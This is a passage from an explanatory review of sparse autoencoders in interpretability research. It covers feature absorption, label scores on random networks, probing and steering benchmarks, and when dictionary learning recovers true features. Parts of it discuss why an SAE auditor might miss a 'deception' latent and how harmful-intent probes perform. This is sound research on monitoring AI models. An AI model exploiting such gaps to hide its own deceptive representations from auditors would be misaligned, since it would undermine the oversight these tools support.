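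This is good evidence that many latents aren't the simplest units available, but weaker evidence about what the simplest units are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a good deal of the "Einstein" latent is left over after subtracting the parts for scientist, German and the letter E. Some of the parts are also odd. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The meta-SAE's latents could be combinations too, because they also depend on the choice of dictionary size and on training that favors sparse codes.

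Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the size of an SAE to suit the task. This is sensible advice for finding a topic in text, but less helpful for listing everything a model represents, since their results give no size at which the list would be complete.

### Why a general latent goes silent

Combining features can also make a latent's name wrong in some cases. Suppose feature p is "starts with S" and feature c is the word "short", and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. c never occurs without p, because "short" starts with S.

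For the activation p + c, an SAE with one latent for each feature has two weights of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. But the SAE could replace the latent for c with a merged latent that points along p + c. Scaled to length 1, the merged latent's direction is (p + c)/√2, so it reconstructs the activation exactly with a weight of √2. The latent for p then has a weight of zero, and the L1 penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41.

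| Activation | Weights with latents p and c | L1 penalty | Weights with p and merged latent | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| p + c | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |
| 2p + c | (2, 1) | 3 | (1, 1.41) | 2.41 |

Reconstruction is perfect with or without the merged latent, but the penalty is lower with it, so training favors merging. In the last row, "starts with S" is twice as strong. The latent for p stays on, but its activation is only half the true strength.

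The encoder can do this by using p − c as its pattern for the first latent, which gives a match of 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The latent still adds exactly p to the reconstruction when it is on, so its decoder direction looks like a clean "starts with S", and the exception appears only in the encoder. If c sometimes occurred alone, the merged latent would not be enough, because rebuilding c would require subtracting p and an SAE's weights can't be negative.

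Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect absorption and demonstrated it with artificial data. They generated activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE learned a merged latent for the pair, and the latent for the first feature switched off whenever the second was present.

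### Absorption in a real model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, because anyone can check the right answer. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and studied its activations at that word with Google's public SAEs. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labeled activations to recognize one property. The probe for each letter gave them a direction for a property, such as "starts with S", that didn't depend on an SAE.

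One latent looked like a clear detector for "starts with S". It had an F1 score of 0.81 and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A different latent, which responded to various spellings of "short", was active on that word instead. Its direction had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

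Chanin and colleagues then tested whether this contribution mattered by setting the "short" latent to zero. This greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, far more than removing any other latent did. After they removed the part of the latent's direction that pointed along the probe's, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that would naturally be labelled as representing the whole word.

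They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes over. It also doesn't work in the model's last layers, where changing the activation at the word has little effect because the model has already copied the letter to a later position.

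Looking at the strongest examples of the "starts with S" latent won't reveal any of this, because they all do start with S. The errors are words that start with S but don't activate the latent. For a latent named "deception", the missed cases could be the ones that matter most. Repeating the training may not reveal the gap either, since the training objective favors it in every run.

### Readable latents in random networks

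A good label might also have little to do with what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random parameters, which had learned nothing about language. In many settings, both sets of SAEs got similar scores for reconstruction and for automatic labels.

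A random network still receives real text, and each token enters it as a different vector. It can therefore have a latent that responds only to the word "bridge", and "the word bridge" would describe that latent accurately. The description is true of the text, but it doesn't show whether training gave the network a concept of bridges or whether the network uses that concept.

A good label score therefore shows that a description predicts when a latent is active. This matters because a latent without such a description is hard to use. To claim that the latent reflects something the model learned, researchers also need to show that a random network doesn't produce latents that score equally well. Heap and colleagues recommend making this comparison routine and measuring how abstract the latents are, since a network that has learned nothing should have trouble grouping different words by meaning.

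Repeatability distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on both a trained and a random GPT-2. The trained model had a large group of stable latents, while the random model had far fewer and its latents were mostly unstable. Descriptions of the random model's latents could still be highly accurate. The result comes from a single architecture, but it gives researchers a second check that doesn't rely on a language model's ability to write plausible labels.

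### Can SAEs detect known concepts?

Another way to judge latents is to use them for a task and compare the results with those of simpler methods. Joshua Engels, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues did this for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used 113 datasets, each with texts labeled by whether they have a certain property. An SAE probe is a classifier trained on the weights of a few selected latents, while an ordinary probe is trained on the activations themselves.

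They concentrated on conditions where SAEs ought to help: few labeled examples, far more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, or a probe tested on a different kind of text from its training data. If latents correspond to real concepts, choosing among them should be easier than finding a direction from scratch with poor data.

SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but a researcher doesn't know in advance which ones. The fairer comparison was therefore between a toolkit of ordinary methods and the same toolkit with SAE probes added, with the method for each dataset chosen without looking at the test results. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed good at exposing faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data, but simple methods without SAEs could do much the same.

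In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results. The team tested how well probes detected harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar types. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training examples well. SAE probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

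The team then trained its SAEs further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions than on the original activations. The reconstructions must have lost, or at least distorted, some of the relevant information. Choosing the wrong latents can't explain the result, because the probes had access to everything the SAE had kept. The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

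These results are strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labeled examples are available. They are weaker evidence on whether the latents are real features. Absorption alone could make a real feature hard to detect with one latent, because the cases that latent misses are spread over many others.

### Steering

Steering tests the other direction, by changing a latent and observing what the model writes. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests how well a method can make Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A good answer must express the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. The simplest alternative to steering is to ask for the concept in the prompt.

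Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters using examples. SAEs weren't competitive. Simple methods were also better than SAEs at recognizing concepts. One of the best used the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that SAEs could perform better than the benchmark had shown. When they used labeled data to select and label the latents, SAEs came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra parameters. They also found that high sparsity might not be crucial for steering.

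The reply makes it harder to blame the dictionary for the poor results, since it seems to have contained useful directions that the original labels didn't identify. But the improved method needs labeled examples of the concept, and avoiding that need is one of the main reasons to use an SAE. Coming close to LoRA also doesn't show that the method beats prompting, which did better than LoRA in the original benchmark. Prompting may not always be an option, for instance when a researcher wants to test whether a model uses a feature, but the aim then is to understand the model rather than to control its writing.

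### Finding unknown concepts

Probes, fine-tuning and prompts all require someone to name the concept first. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues defended SAEs on this basis in 2025, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They accept that SAEs may be worse at detecting or steering a concept a researcher already has in mind, but a researcher who doesn't know what to look for can't label the examples needed to train a probe.

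Movva and colleagues had already used SAEs this way to generate hypotheses about text. Suppose a newspaper wants to know why readers click on some headlines more than others. The method trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines and selects the latents that best predict clicks. A language model then describes each latent, perhaps as "asks the reader a question". The newspaper can check this on other headlines by marking which ones ask a question and comparing their clicks with the rest.

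The last step makes the defense convincing because the conclusion no longer depends on the latent. The comparison of headlines is still valid even if the latent misses a third of all questions or another seed would have produced a different one. OpenAI's work on the "toxic persona" latent is similar. The researchers had no reason to train a probe for that persona until they found the latent with an SAE, and they then tested the latent by changing its activity.

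Discovery is a narrower use of SAEs than many researchers had hoped for. It works when a useful latent turns up, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. An auditor who sees no latent for deception in one SAE may have used an unlucky seed or too small a dictionary, or the feature may be spread over more specific latents. Running several SAEs of different sizes would reduce the first two risks but wouldn't eliminate the third, because larger SAEs have more absorption.

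### When an SAE can recover the true features

Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer studied a simpler version of this problem in 2015, before SAEs became popular. Their paper, *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?*, asks when sparse data determine the dictionary that produced them. They assumed noiseless data in which each point uses at most s components. They found conditions under which any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every data point from at most s components must match the original, except for the order and scale of its components.

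For example, if each data point has two active components, points that combine p and q lie in one plane, and points that combine p and r lie in another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of p. With enough data from enough combinations, every component is the line where some of these planes meet, so the data determine all the components.

This also explains the failures above. If p, q and r all lie in one plane, every pair of them produces the same plane and there are no lines to find, as happens with the 20 crowded components in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues. If c occurs only with p, every plane or larger space that contains c also contains p. The data then determine the plane of p and c, but not which direction in it is c. The SAE still has to learn one direction, and the sparsity penalty pushes it toward the merged latent.

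The theory also assumes the right sparsity level, which researchers have to choose. Suppose three activations, p, c and p + c, are equally common, and an SAE has two latents but may use only one at a time. If the latents point along p and c, the SAE reconstructs the first two activations perfectly but misses half of the third, for a total squared error of 1. Tilting the first latent about 32 degrees toward c makes the reconstruction of p slightly worse and that of p + c much better, so the total error falls to 0.38. The best dictionary under this limit therefore contains a mixture of p and c, although both are real features that sometimes occur alone.

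Allowing too many active latents causes a different problem. If the SAE can use both latents every time, p and c fit perfectly, but so does any other pair of directions that encloses all three activations, and training does not favor the true pair. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix features when they allow too few active latents, especially features that tend to occur together, and can also mix them when they allow too many. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs allow too few.

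Their result undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. If that number is too low, an SAE with the true features can reconstruct activations less accurately than one with tilted latents, as in the example. The right number may also vary between tokens.

Even with the right sparsity level, training may not reach the best dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE's objective. Even when the dictionary is correct, the encoder can miss the sparsest code because it computes each code in one pass. The uniqueness theorem applies only to a dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly, so it doesn't apply to the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.
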